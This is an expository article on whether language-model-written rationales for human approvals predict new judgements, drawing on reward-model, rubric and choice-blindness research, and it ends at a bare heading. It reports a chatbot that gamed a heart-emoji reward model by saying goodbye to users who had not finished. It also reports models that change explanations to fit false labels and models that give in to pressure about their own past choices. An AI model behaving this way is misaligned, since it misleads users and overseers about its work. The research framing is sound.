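# Testing whether an AI's explanation of human approvals predicts new judgements

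## Human approvals and the reasons inferred from them

Developers of AI systems collect human verdicts on their systems' outputs and use them to train new models and rank existing ones. For example, a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, a paid annotator picks the better of two answers, or a manager approves one draft email and sends back the next. Few people give reasons for their verdicts, so researchers have begun to give batches of verdicts to large language models and ask what the person seems to want. The model answers with a sentence or a short list of principles that sounds sensible and fits most of the batch. This is weak evidence that the answer describes the person, because a model can write a plausible answer for almost any batch. Better evidence comes from testing whether the answer predicts verdicts the model had not seen when it wrote it, including verdicts on new cases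 designed to expose its errors.

### What approval data record

An approval judgement is a person's recorded verdict on a case, either approving or rejecting a single item or choosing the better of two. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical record of a pairwise choice as a prompt, two model responses and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. The annotator may have weighed accuracy against length, or disliked a phrase in the opening line, but the record doesn't include these reasons. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) adds that the considerations behind a choice often conflict and depend on context, so there may be no single stable rule to recover.

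Approve-or-reject data can contain even less information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a message, labelling a message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so nearly all the zeros mean only that the user didn't react, which may be because the answer was poor or because she never uses emojis. A manager who has to approve or reject every draft gives much clearer data, though she still gives no reasons.

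The usual next step is to train a second model to predict the verdicts. Such a model is a black-box predictor, meaning that it gives no readable reason for the verdicts it predicts. Developers call it a reward model when they use its score to train or select AI outputs. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples to estimate the probability that a given response will receive a heart. They raised the share of hearts in the examples to a tenth so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts that Meta then observed among live users.

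### Why a developer wants the reason as well

Past verdicts usually fit more than one reason, and those reasons lead to different verdicts on new cases, so a score of that quality is not enough. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote chat transcripts expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might hold those preferences because she favours affordable things, because she favours American things, or simply because she likes those cheeses. The researchers took two copies of one language model and trained one on documents that gave the affordability reason and the other on documents that gave the pro-American reason. They then trained both on the same cheese transcripts. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on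 economic and cultural questions. Training on identical verdicts can therefore lead to very different behaviour on new cases. The researchers call this a toy demonstration, and it concerns reasons that they put into a model, which is easier than inferring a person's reasons.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in real preference data. The researchers searched seven datasets for features that distinguish the winning response from the losing one. In one of them, Community Alignment, a response that emphasised sustainability had a predicted chance of winning 34 percentage points lower than one that did not, with length held constant. The annotators may have been rejecting irrelevant material rather than concern for the environment. Three quarters of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and when the researchers read the examples,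 they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. "She rejects talk of sustainability" and "she rejects irrelevant material" predict the same verdict on a question about a birthday party, but opposite verdicts on one about home insulation. A reward model that has learned the first rule when the second is correct will mark down the home insulation answers that the user wanted.

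Developers also want reasons so that they can spot bias in the people who did the judging. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, Movva and colleagues found that a refusal lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 points. In many of these cases the refusal was correct and the rival answer was unsafe. They used the description of this pattern to find the examples responsible, reversed the labels on the thousand clearest, and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% (guessing would give 25%) to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly extracted written grading criteria from reward models at OpenAI. One set, drawn from the preferences of ordinary chat users, ranked concrete deliverables above accuracy. In a separate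 test on web pages, a reward model trained on people's aesthetic judgements gave the higher score to an attractive page with broken buttons.

Meta's heart-predictor illustrates the problem with optimising for a criterion nobody can see. Users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to score highly on the predictor, hearts rose by 28% in the most heavily optimised version, and the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations it repeatedly said goodbye to people who had not finished. If a written list of criteria had included "prefers replies that say goodbye", an engineer could have removed it before training began.

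The third attraction of a reason in words is that a person can edit it. But Sodhi and colleagues say they do not yet know how reliably a change to the written criteria carries through to the behaviour of a model trained on them.

### What counts as a rationale, and who reads it

A rationale here means a statement in words of why the person approves, general enough to be used to judge new cases. The word has an older use in research on language technology, where it means an annotator's explanation of her own label, often given by highlighting the words in the text that led her to choose it. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) surveys that work. Researchers collect these highlights to train better models and to catch careless labelling. A highlight comes from the person herself but covers only one text. "She liked the second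 paragraph" would count as a rationale in the older sense but not in the sense used here, because it can't be used to judge any other draft.

Applying a rationale to a case requires interpretation. If the rationale is that a manager approves drafts that apologise, somebody has to decide whether "we're sorry to hear that" is an apology or a pleasantry. The reader is the model or person who decides which verdict the rationale implies for a given case. Readers can reach different verdicts from the same rationale. Clifford and colleagues turned lists of up to 30 principles into verdicts in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose between two responses. In the other, a model judged the pair on each principle separately, and the majority decided the verdict. Using the same principles, the two procedures agreed on only 73% of the test cases.

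A long list of principles leaves a lot open, such as which one takes priority when two conflict, but even a single principle can produce different answers from different models. The same researchers gave different models one principle at a time and asked which of two responses it favoured. Where both models classed the principle as applicable, their answers matched 73% of the time, against 81% when a model was compared with itself. Any accuracy figure for a rationale therefore depends on both the rationale and its reader, and either may be the cause of a poor score.

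### How a language model writes one

A developer can easily get a rationale from a language model by pasting judged cases into a prompt, marking which ones the person approved, and asking for a principle that explains the pattern. Inverse Constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, does this one pair at a time and then keeps the principles that best match the labels. A typical one is "select the more polite output". In asking for a principle, the developer assumes that there is a reason to find. But any two drafts differ in length, warmth, layout, vocabulary, sentence order and many other ways, and the model was trained on enough human argument to make most of those differences sound like reasons for a decision.

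A language model will give reasons for whichever judgement it has to explain. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) includes two prompts that illustrate this. One is an instruction to argue that a given answer to a question is plausible, "no matter what", and to be as creative as necessary. The other is an instruction, in almost the same words, to argue against the answer. Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human preferences and ran their method again, and the model wrote principles for the reversed set. Reversed labels still follow a pattern, so this result alone does not prove that a model would find reasons for random labels. But it does mean that a sensible-sounding principle is weak evidence of which way the person judged.

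There is also evidence that the stated reason can change while the verdict stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked language models to choose between two summaries of a document and explain the choice. They then added false labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from older software, without changing the texts. They measured, among other things, how much the explanation changed when the choice did not, and they report substantial rationalisation that followed the labels. The models were explaining their own verdicts rather than a manager's, but a model that changes its explanation to fit a false label is likely to do so at least as much when it is told the verdict. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that any claim to have explained a human decision needs evidence that distinguishes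 the proposed explanation from reasons written by a system that already knew the decision. People can also miss changes to their own verdicts. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 39 of 50 annotators noticed none of the four times researchers secretly swapped their choice.

The simplest safeguard is to test the rationale on held-out judgements, which are verdicts that the developer uses only for testing and does not show to the person or model that writes the rationale. Because a model has never seen these cases, it cannot tailor its reasons to them as it can to the cases in its prompt.

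### An invented example: the support manager

This example and its numbers are invented. A company uses an AI system to draft replies to customer complaints, and a support manager approves or rejects each draft before it goes out. She has judged 200 drafts. The developer wants the system to send the drafts she would approve and pass her only the rest, so he needs to know what she is looking for. He splits the 200 judgements into two halves, each with 60 approvals and 40 rejections. He gives one half to a language model to write rationales and sets the other half aside as held-out judgements.

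The model proposes three rationales. Rationale A is that she approves drafts that apologise before offering a fix. Rationale B is that she approves drafts under 120 words. Rationale C is A plus 20 exceptions, each added to correct A's wrong verdict on one draft in the first half. One exception might read "unless the customer has already written twice that day". The developer can't tell whether this is a real policy of hers or only reflects a single draft she rejected because she was in a hurry.

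A support manager might care about any of the three. A suggests that she values courtesy, and B that she thinks customers do not read long emails. But apology and brevity usually occur together in her data. A short draft that opens with an apology is approved under both A and B, and a long one that never apologises is rejected under both, so most of the 200 drafts are no help in choosing between them. The long drafts that apologise first and the short drafts that go straight to the refund do help, but there are few of either.

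That coincidence will not hold for new complaints. Suppose, still in the invented case, that a customer has been billed twice on each of three accounts. A proper answer takes 200 words, and the system's draft begins with an apology. The draft goes out at once under A and waits for the manager under B, while under C the outcome depends on whether one of the 20 exceptions applies. If the developer picks the wrong rationale, the system will either send replies that the manager would have stopped or hold replies that she would have approved, and in both cases it will have a reasonable explanation on file. The developer therefore needs to find out which of A, B and C, if any, should guide decisions on new drafts.

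## Fitting past approvals, predicting new ones and finding the cause

The developer in the invented example could defend any of his three rationales by saying that it explains the manager's verdicts. He might mean that it fits the verdicts the language model was given, that it predicts others, or that it names what makes her approve. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a rationale even if the next is false.

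### Three claims about one rationale

Here y(x) is the person's verdict on a case x, and R(x) is the verdict that a rationale R implies when a given reader applies it. A rationale is consistent if R(x) equals y(x) on the cases its writer used. It is predictive if, on cases that played no part in the writing, R(x) matches y(x) more often than stated baselines do, such as approving everything. It is causal if it names a feature that would change y(x) if it changed and the rest of the case stayed the same. Consistency and prediction can be tested by comparing implied verdicts with recorded ones. The causal claim is about a verdict the person may never have given, so records cannot settle it without further assumptions.

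In the invented example, rationale A, the apology rule, is wrong on 20 of the first 100 drafts, and C's exceptions correct all 20. When one of those exceptions applies to a new draft, C reverses A's verdict, so C is right exactly when A is wrong. Suppose the exceptions record accidents that have no bearing on her other verdicts, and A is right on four new drafts in five. If ten drafts in the held-out half trigger an exception, A would be right on eight of them and C on two. C would then finish six verdicts behind A on that half, after leading by 20 on the half it was written from.

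Rationale B, the length rule, could predict well and still be wrong about why the manager approves drafts. Suppose she cares about the apology, not length, and 90 of the 100 held-out drafts are either short with an apology or long without one. A and B imply the same verdict on those 90, so their scores can't differ by more than ten percentage points. B may comfortably beat the 60% the developer would get by predicting approval every time. He would discover the mistake only when the two features stopped occurring together, for instance if a new version of the drafting system wrote long drafts with apologies.

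A true cause can also be useless for prediction. The invented manager would presumably reject any draft that insulted the customer. But if the system never writes insults, a rationale that mentions only insults will predict approval for every draft and score no better than the baseline. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) warns that researchers in many disciplines build models almost entirely for causal explanation and assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. A developer whose rationale scores well on held-out judgements is more likely to make the reverse mistake and assume that the rationale gives the real reason for the approvals.

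### What a label-recovery check can establish

Some recent systems for writing rationales check each rationale against the judgement it was written to explain, which is easily mistaken for a test of prediction. These systems produce rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) have a large language model examine each response under headings such as factual accuracy and completeness, quoting the passage behind every finding. The model then turns the differences between the two sets of findings into a short rubric. Next, a model judges the same pair with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers keep the rubric only if this verdict matches the original label. They use the rubrics they keep to train a smaller model that writes a rubric for any new pair.

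*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a similar procedure for generated and edited images. Given two images and the person's preference between them, a model writes five candidate rubrics to explain that preference. A separate model call checks whether each rubric picks out the preferred image. If a rubric fails, a model revises it using the critique, up to five times, and the pipeline discards it if it never passes. Another call merges the remaining rubrics into a single rubric for the whole task.

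Checking a rubric against the pair that produced it is worthwhile because it removes rubrics that favour the wrong response, as well as those too vague or contradictory for a reader to recover the verdict from them. A rubric that fails on its own pair is unlikely to do better on others.

However, a rule based on almost any real difference between two responses can select the preferred one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. The preferred answer is one paragraph, while the rejected answer is a long document with a numbered list that breaks off mid-sentence. Their system wrote two rules for the pair: the answer must not be cut off, and it must not include headings or bullet points that nobody asked for. Either rule alone selects the preferred answer. The rule "choose the shorter answer" would also select it, as would "avoid the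 word 'pioneering'", a word that occurs only in the rejected answer. These rules would give different verdicts on other pairs, but they all fit this one, so the fit is no reason to prefer any of them.

The model acting as reader may also recover the label without help from the rubric. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge model, given no rubric, picked the response marked as better 76.4% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. On pairs like those, an empty rubric would pass the check about three times in four. The order of the pair can also affect the result. In tests from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, again without a rubric, agreed with people on 91.7% of image pairs in their original order but on only 61.5% when the researchers swapped the images. If a developer runs the check in only one order, some rubrics will pass because of the preferred image's position.

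About 87% of the rubrics in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* passed the check at the first attempt. Roughly one in ten passed only after revisions meant to make them pass, and the pipeline discarded fewer than 4%. The paper presents these figures as a sign that the rubric-writing process is stable. An easy check could also produce them, since the model that wrote each rubric already had the answer. The paper calls the check "a weak safeguard against self-reinforcing errors", which seems right.

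An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives further evidence that a list of criteria can recover verdicts without every entry mattering. They used an older collection of machine-written rubrics, in which most examples had at least seven criteria. They deleted between one and three criteria at random and retrained a reward model on the rest. The model's accuracy was 95.65% before the deletions and never changed by more than 0.42 percentage points. The criteria may have overlapped, so that the remaining ones made up for those deleted, but either way the list's success was poor evidence for any single entry.

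Both papers have evidence of prediction, but it comes from benchmark pairs, not from the check. The same 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% with rubrics from Liu and colleagues' method, up from 76.4%, but only 79.0% with rubrics from a model trained without the diagnosis step. The gains in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points across three judge models and four sets of image pairs. It is hard to say how much label recovery contributed to either result. Liu and colleagues don't report how many rubrics failed their check or how the system performs without it.

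The two scores also measure different things. Liu and colleagues' system writes a new rubric for every pair, so its score measures the rubric-writing model rather than any one general rationale. The merged rubric in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* is closer to a rationale in the sense used here, because a judge applies one fixed text to thousands of new pairs.

Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that their method finds the "exact causal factors" behind preferences. Neither the check nor the benchmark scores can support this, because a language model picked out the factors by comparing two finished texts, and nobody changed a response and asked an annotator to choose again.

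### Predicting a judge without describing her thinking

Psychologists ran into the gap between predicting verdicts and explaining them long before language models existed. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wanted to describe how clinicians combine information about a patient. He gave his judges only sets of scores, so that he knew everything they had to go on, and looked for a formula that reproduced their ratings. The simplest is a weighted sum:

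J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

Here J is the rating and each X is one of the k scores. The researcher chooses the weights A so that the sum correlates as closely as possible with the judge's actual ratings.

Two of the judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores per person. The weighted sums correlated at 0.948 with one judge's ratings and at 0.829 with the other's. On a further sample of cases the correlations were 0.937 and 0.837, so the formulas also predicted ratings they had not been fitted to. Hoffman also asked the judges to rate the same people again several days later, and neither repeated the first ratings exactly. After allowing for this inconsistency, he found that one formula predicted the first judge's ratings almost perfectly, while the other left about 18% of the variation in the second judge's ratings unexplained.

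Even so, Hoffman did not claim to have found out how either judge thought. Suppose that the formula X + Y predicts a judge's ratings from two positive scores. The square root of X² + Y² + 2XY predicts them equally well, because the two expressions are then equal. We therefore cannot tell from the ratings which calculation the judge performs, if she performs either. Hoffman compared this to the minerals calcite and aragonite. Both are calcium carbonate, so a chemist would write the same formula for each, but their crystals have different structures, which a mineralogist can tell apart with optical tests. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite, and Hoffman borrowed the word. A paramorphic representation of a judge reproduces her judgements, but no one knows how completely or accurately it captures the process behind them.

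For a developer, though, some of these ambiguities matter much more than others. Hoffman's two formulas agree on every possible pair of positive scores, so systems using either one would behave identically. In the invented example, a system using rationale A would send customers different drafts from one using rationale B. The causal claim covers only what she would do if the apology were removed from a draft, not her thinking. She might insist on apologies out of sympathy for customers or because a director once complained, but removing the apology would change her verdict in either case.

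Hoffman also gives a textbook example in which a feature improves prediction even though the judge might never have seen it. One score has a correlation of 0.4 with the judge's ratings. Another has no correlation with the ratings but a correlation of 0.707 with the first score. When a researcher puts both into the formula, the uncorrelated score receives a weight of −0.566, and the formula's correlation with the ratings rises from 0.4 to 0.566. The uncorrelated score helps because it cancels out the part of the first score that is unrelated to the ratings. Its weight would be the same if the judge had never seen it.

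His remedy was to multiply each weight by that score's own correlation with the ratings and divide by the square of the formula's overall correlation. In the textbook example, this gives the useful score a relative weight of 1 and the other 0. Hoffman then considers a judge who estimates pupils' intelligence from their school records and ignores their fathers' IQ, although school records and fathers' IQ are highly correlated. If the father's IQ is linked to her ratings only through the school record, it correctly gets a weight of zero, provided the school record is also in the formula. Hoffman could make sure it was because he controlled what his judges saw, but a developer with a folder of emails can't be sure the formula includes everything that matters. If the invented developer has counted the words in each draft but not recorded whether it apologises, the formula will give length the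 weight that belongs to the apology.

A formula that looks more like a judge's reasoning may not predict any better. One psychologist gave a detailed account of how he combined eight personality scores, paying most attention to extreme values and reading some scores in pairs. Hoffman built a formula with those features, and its results correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary weighted sum. Hoffman warns against generalising from this one judge, but the result is a reason not to assume that the formula that predicts best also best describes the judge's reasoning.

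### Why a successful prediction counts for more than a good fit

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a theory deserves extra credit for predicting a result its author did not already have. They call it accommodation when a theory fits data its author already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. A rubric that passes a label-recovery check has accommodated its label, because the system used the label to write the rubric.

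For Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, the key to the difference is overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of a particular set of data as if they were part of the pattern. Applied to approvals, the argument has five premises:

1. A person's recorded verdicts reflect her standards, but also accidents such as haste or a misread line.
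2. A writer who has seen the verdicts, and can add as many conditions as he likes, can fit the accidents as well as the standards.
3. He can therefore achieve a close fit whether or not the conditions he adds reflect her standards.
4. Accidents seldom repeat themselves, so conditions based on them will tend to fail on verdicts the writer has not seen, while conditions that reflect her standards will tend to succeed.
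5. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first makes it more probable than the second does.

Correctly predicting unseen verdicts is therefore evidence that a rationale reflects the person's standards, while closely fitting verdicts the writer has seen is much weaker evidence, or none.

Correct predictions can be much stronger evidence than a good fit to past approvals. In the invented example, C fits the first half perfectly whether its exceptions are real policies or accidents, so the fit favours neither possibility. Suppose that three of the exceptions each apply to one held-out draft, and that C is right all three times. If the exceptions are policies that the manager always follows, this result has a probability of 1. If they are unrelated accidents, C is right only when A happens to be wrong, which is one time in five, so the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 ×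 0.2, or 0.008. The three correct predictions therefore favour policies over accidents by 125 to 1.

Some philosophers think it does not matter whether people see the theory or the data first. Suppose one developer reads all 200 of the invented manager's verdicts and then writes rationale A. A colleague guesses A before seeing any verdicts, then checks it against the same 200. Both now have the same rationale and the same evidence, and the fit between them is equally good. It is hard to see why the colleague should be more confident in A merely because she wrote it down earlier.

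Yet most people would object if the first developer claimed to have guessed it too. *State of the field*, a 2013 article on why novel prediction matters, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she already had. It cites the philosopher Gardner's view that such a lie is like fabricating experimental results. A natural explanation is that she is claiming more support for her theory than she has, which makes sense only if fitting a theory to known data supports it less than predicting the data would. But this reaction is evidence of what people believe about confirmation, and they could be wrong.

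Hitchcock and Sober take the objection seriously but still give prediction an advantage. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it doesn't guard against overfitting. On this view, the order of events matters because it is evidence of how someone arrived at a rationale. The colleague who guessed A in advance cannot have adjusted it to verdicts she hadn't seen. The developer who read all 200 could have, but if he considered only a few one-clause rationales, he was unlikely to fit accidental patterns, and his evidence for A is nearly as good as hers. If he had kept adding exceptions until everything fitted, as in C, his evidence would be much worse.

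The objection is therefore strongest for someone who knows exactly how the writer arrived at a rationale. A developer who uses a language model rarely knows this. He gets one sentence and can't tell how many others would have fitted, or how far the model tailored the wording to a few odd cases. He can limit the rationale's length, which reduces the room for overfitting, and he can test it on held-out judgements without knowing how the model produced it.

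Writing the rationale before collecting the verdicts is not enough to prevent overfitting. A developer could have a model write a thousand rationales before the manager judges her first draft, then keep the one that best fits her verdicts. Luck would inflate that rationale's score because he used the verdicts to choose it. Prediction keeps its advantage only if the test verdicts influence neither the writing nor the choice of the rationale, which is why repeatedly using the same held-out judgements causes trouble.

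The assumption that accidents seldom repeat also depends on how the developer divides the data. Suppose the invented manager has judged a dozen drafts to one unusually difficult customer, and six fall in each half. An exception that fits only this customer will succeed on the held-out drafts and look like a general policy. The link between brevity and apology is a harder problem, because the drafting system produces it and it will appear in both halves however the data are divided. B will therefore predict the held-out verdicts for the same reason that it fitted the earlier ones. Held-out judgements can expose C's exceptions, but they do little to distinguish A from B.

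## Why a person's agreement with a rationale is weak evidence for it

In the invented example, held-out drafts do little to separate rationale A from rationale B, so the developer might take the easy step of showing the manager rationale A and asking whether it is her reason. Her endorsement would be weak evidence, even though she seems to be the one person who knows, because psychologists have found that people sometimes accept reasons that had no effect on them and deny ones that did. Asking can also change how a person judges afterwards.

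A yes is hard to interpret in any case, since the manager might agree with A because it names her reason or because it flatters her. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) similarly argues that when study participants pick the better of two model-written rationales, their choices give little insight into what made it better. Asking other people to check a rationale doesn't settle whether it gives the real reason either. For *PALMs* (2026), two annotators versed in psychology each rated 600 model-written rationales on how well they used their assigned psychological concepts. They agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). But two raters can agree that a rationale appeals to loyalty without knowing whether loyalty influenced the choice.

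### Wrong denials and wrong agreements

The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly.

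People also accept false explanations. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The two versions had practically the same emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. The researchers named a possible influence and asked people whether it had affected them, which is close to what the developer would be doing.

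Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that when people are asked about an influence, they judge whether it would plausibly have that effect instead of recalling how they decided. It seems plausible that a messy crib would make a sad scene sadder, but not that a stocking's position on a table would make someone prefer it. If this is right, the manager's agreement doesn't independently confirm what the language model wrote. The model proposed the apology rule because it is a plausible reason to approve a customer-service email, and she may accept it for the same reason.

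A further experiment tested this explanation. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and then said how each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how each detail would influence the ratings. For the applicant's intelligence, participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For how much participants liked her, their reports correlated at −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. However, each correlation covers only five details, and critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons.

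Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong about ordinary approvals. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study also misunderstand what introspection is about. A shopper could, for instance, be right that one pair seemed better made without knowing that its position made it seem so. Her answer may then count as self-knowledge, but it doesn't help us find a causal rationale, because moving the stockings would change her choice and her answer gives us no reason to expect that.

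### Reasons for choices people did not make

The stockings study shows that position influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper's stated reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

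Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including everyone who reported a suspicion afterwards, the figure is at most 26%. On average, participants explained their choice of a swapped face as confidently and in as much detail as their choice of a face they had actually chosen. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness. When the researchers described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted the swaps.

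People may not care much which stranger is prettier, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came off, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. The experimenter then read the altered opinions back to them ("so you do agree that...?") and asked them to explain.

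Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said. People were more likely to correct a reversal the further their rating was from the middle of the scale, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the very ends.

The study closest to the work of AI annotators is *Aligning to Illusions*, published by Wenbin Wu in March 2026. Wu asked 50 people recruited online to choose the better of two chatbot answers, 20 times each. Four times, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). One annotator had chosen an answer that mentioned Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown the other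 answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the annotator praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu then had language models sort the justifications by the text they drew on, and checked the results by hand:

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traces to the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Traces to the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |
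| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% |

The 91% figure is therefore easy to overinterpret. Only about a fifth of the justifications were clearly about an answer the annotator had rejected, and a larger share were about the answer they had actually preferred. Some annotators may also have noticed the swaps without saying so. Nine who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

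This is also a small study by one author, and its design made swaps hard to catch. The annotators were reading unfamiliar text and couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their justifications. Many may have had little preference, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. A manager who reads complaints every day and has both drafts in front of her might notice far more swaps.

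These experiments show that a person can give a fluent, confident reason for a choice she never made, so fluency and confidence are poor signs that a reason produced the choice. None of the experiments asked anyone to endorse a general rationale, but the developer's question, "so you approve drafts that apologise?", is uncomfortably similar to the one asked in the park.

Having a language model check the rationale instead of the manager would not avoid the problem. Wu told 15 models, without pressing them, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu left that reasoning out, one model, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to accepting 51.7%. Mild social pressure was even more effective. When Wu told the models that the other answer was much better and that they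 should reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

### How agreeing can change later judgements

The manager's agreement may also affect the verdicts the developer wants to predict. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the face experiment with 40 people and then had them choose from the same pairs again, with no swaps. Participants chose the same face as before 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap the first time, but only 56.6% of the time when there had been one. The figure fell to 43.8% for swaps they had not noticed, so in most of those cases they now chose the face they had originally turned down. People may be more likely to miss a swap when they have no strong preference, which would lower the 43.8% figure. The 56.6% figure doesn't have this problem because it includes every swap, noticed or not.

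It is less clear whether such changes carry over to more important decisions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey before a Swedish election, which shifted how they intended to vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were also less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration.

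All these experiments involved a false record of what someone had chosen, whereas the developer would only show the manager a sentence. *Arguments that Alter Minds* is closer to the developer's case. The researchers showed people model-written arguments for or against an answer to a question and measured how plausible they found the answer. On one set of questions, arguments against an answer lowered its average rating in 69% of cases and raised it in 2%. On a second set, they lowered it in 33% and raised it in 9%. Arguments in favour had little overall effect. They raised the average rating in 28% of cases on the first set and 30% on the second, but lowered it in 22% and 27%. So reading a rationale can change a judgement, though not always in the direction the rationale supports.

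Showing the manager a rationale can change how she judges, which could badly mislead the developer. Suppose she has been approving six in ten of the short drafts that go straight to the refund. Rationale A implies that she should reject them all, so it matches her verdicts on four in ten. The developer shows her A, she likes it, and from then on she approves only two in ten of these drafts. A now matches her verdicts on eight in ten. Anyone who tested it on her new verdicts would think it a good account of how she judges, although it was a poor fit for the verdicts it was written to explain. The developer can avoid this by collecting all his test verdicts before he shows her any rationale.

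### When people do know their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their own reactions accurately when the real influence is easy to notice and plausible, and when few other plausible explanations are available. For example, someone who is hit by a stranger will know why she dislikes him. They also expected accuracy from people whose training gives them explicit rules. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, for example, could say with at least some accuracy how much weight they gave to different pieces of information. A support manager who follows a written refund policy may be in the same position.

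Other psychologists are more optimistic about verbal reports. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that these reports are a rich source of data that researchers can combine with other data.

A person can report their reasons accurately without drawing on anything private. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a person's report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The developer could apply this test by asking a manager at another company which of A and B sounds more likely. If that manager also picks A, the first manager's agreement may reflect what people in customer service generally believe about apologies. A correct reason would still be useful, but the developer would have learned little from asking the first manager.

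She does know things an outsider couldn't guess. She might remember rejecting six drafts in one week because the refund system was down, which would explain several of the exceptions in rationale C. He should ask about such things soon after the verdicts, because people forget what they were looking at and give a stock explanation instead.

### What a developer can do with an endorsement

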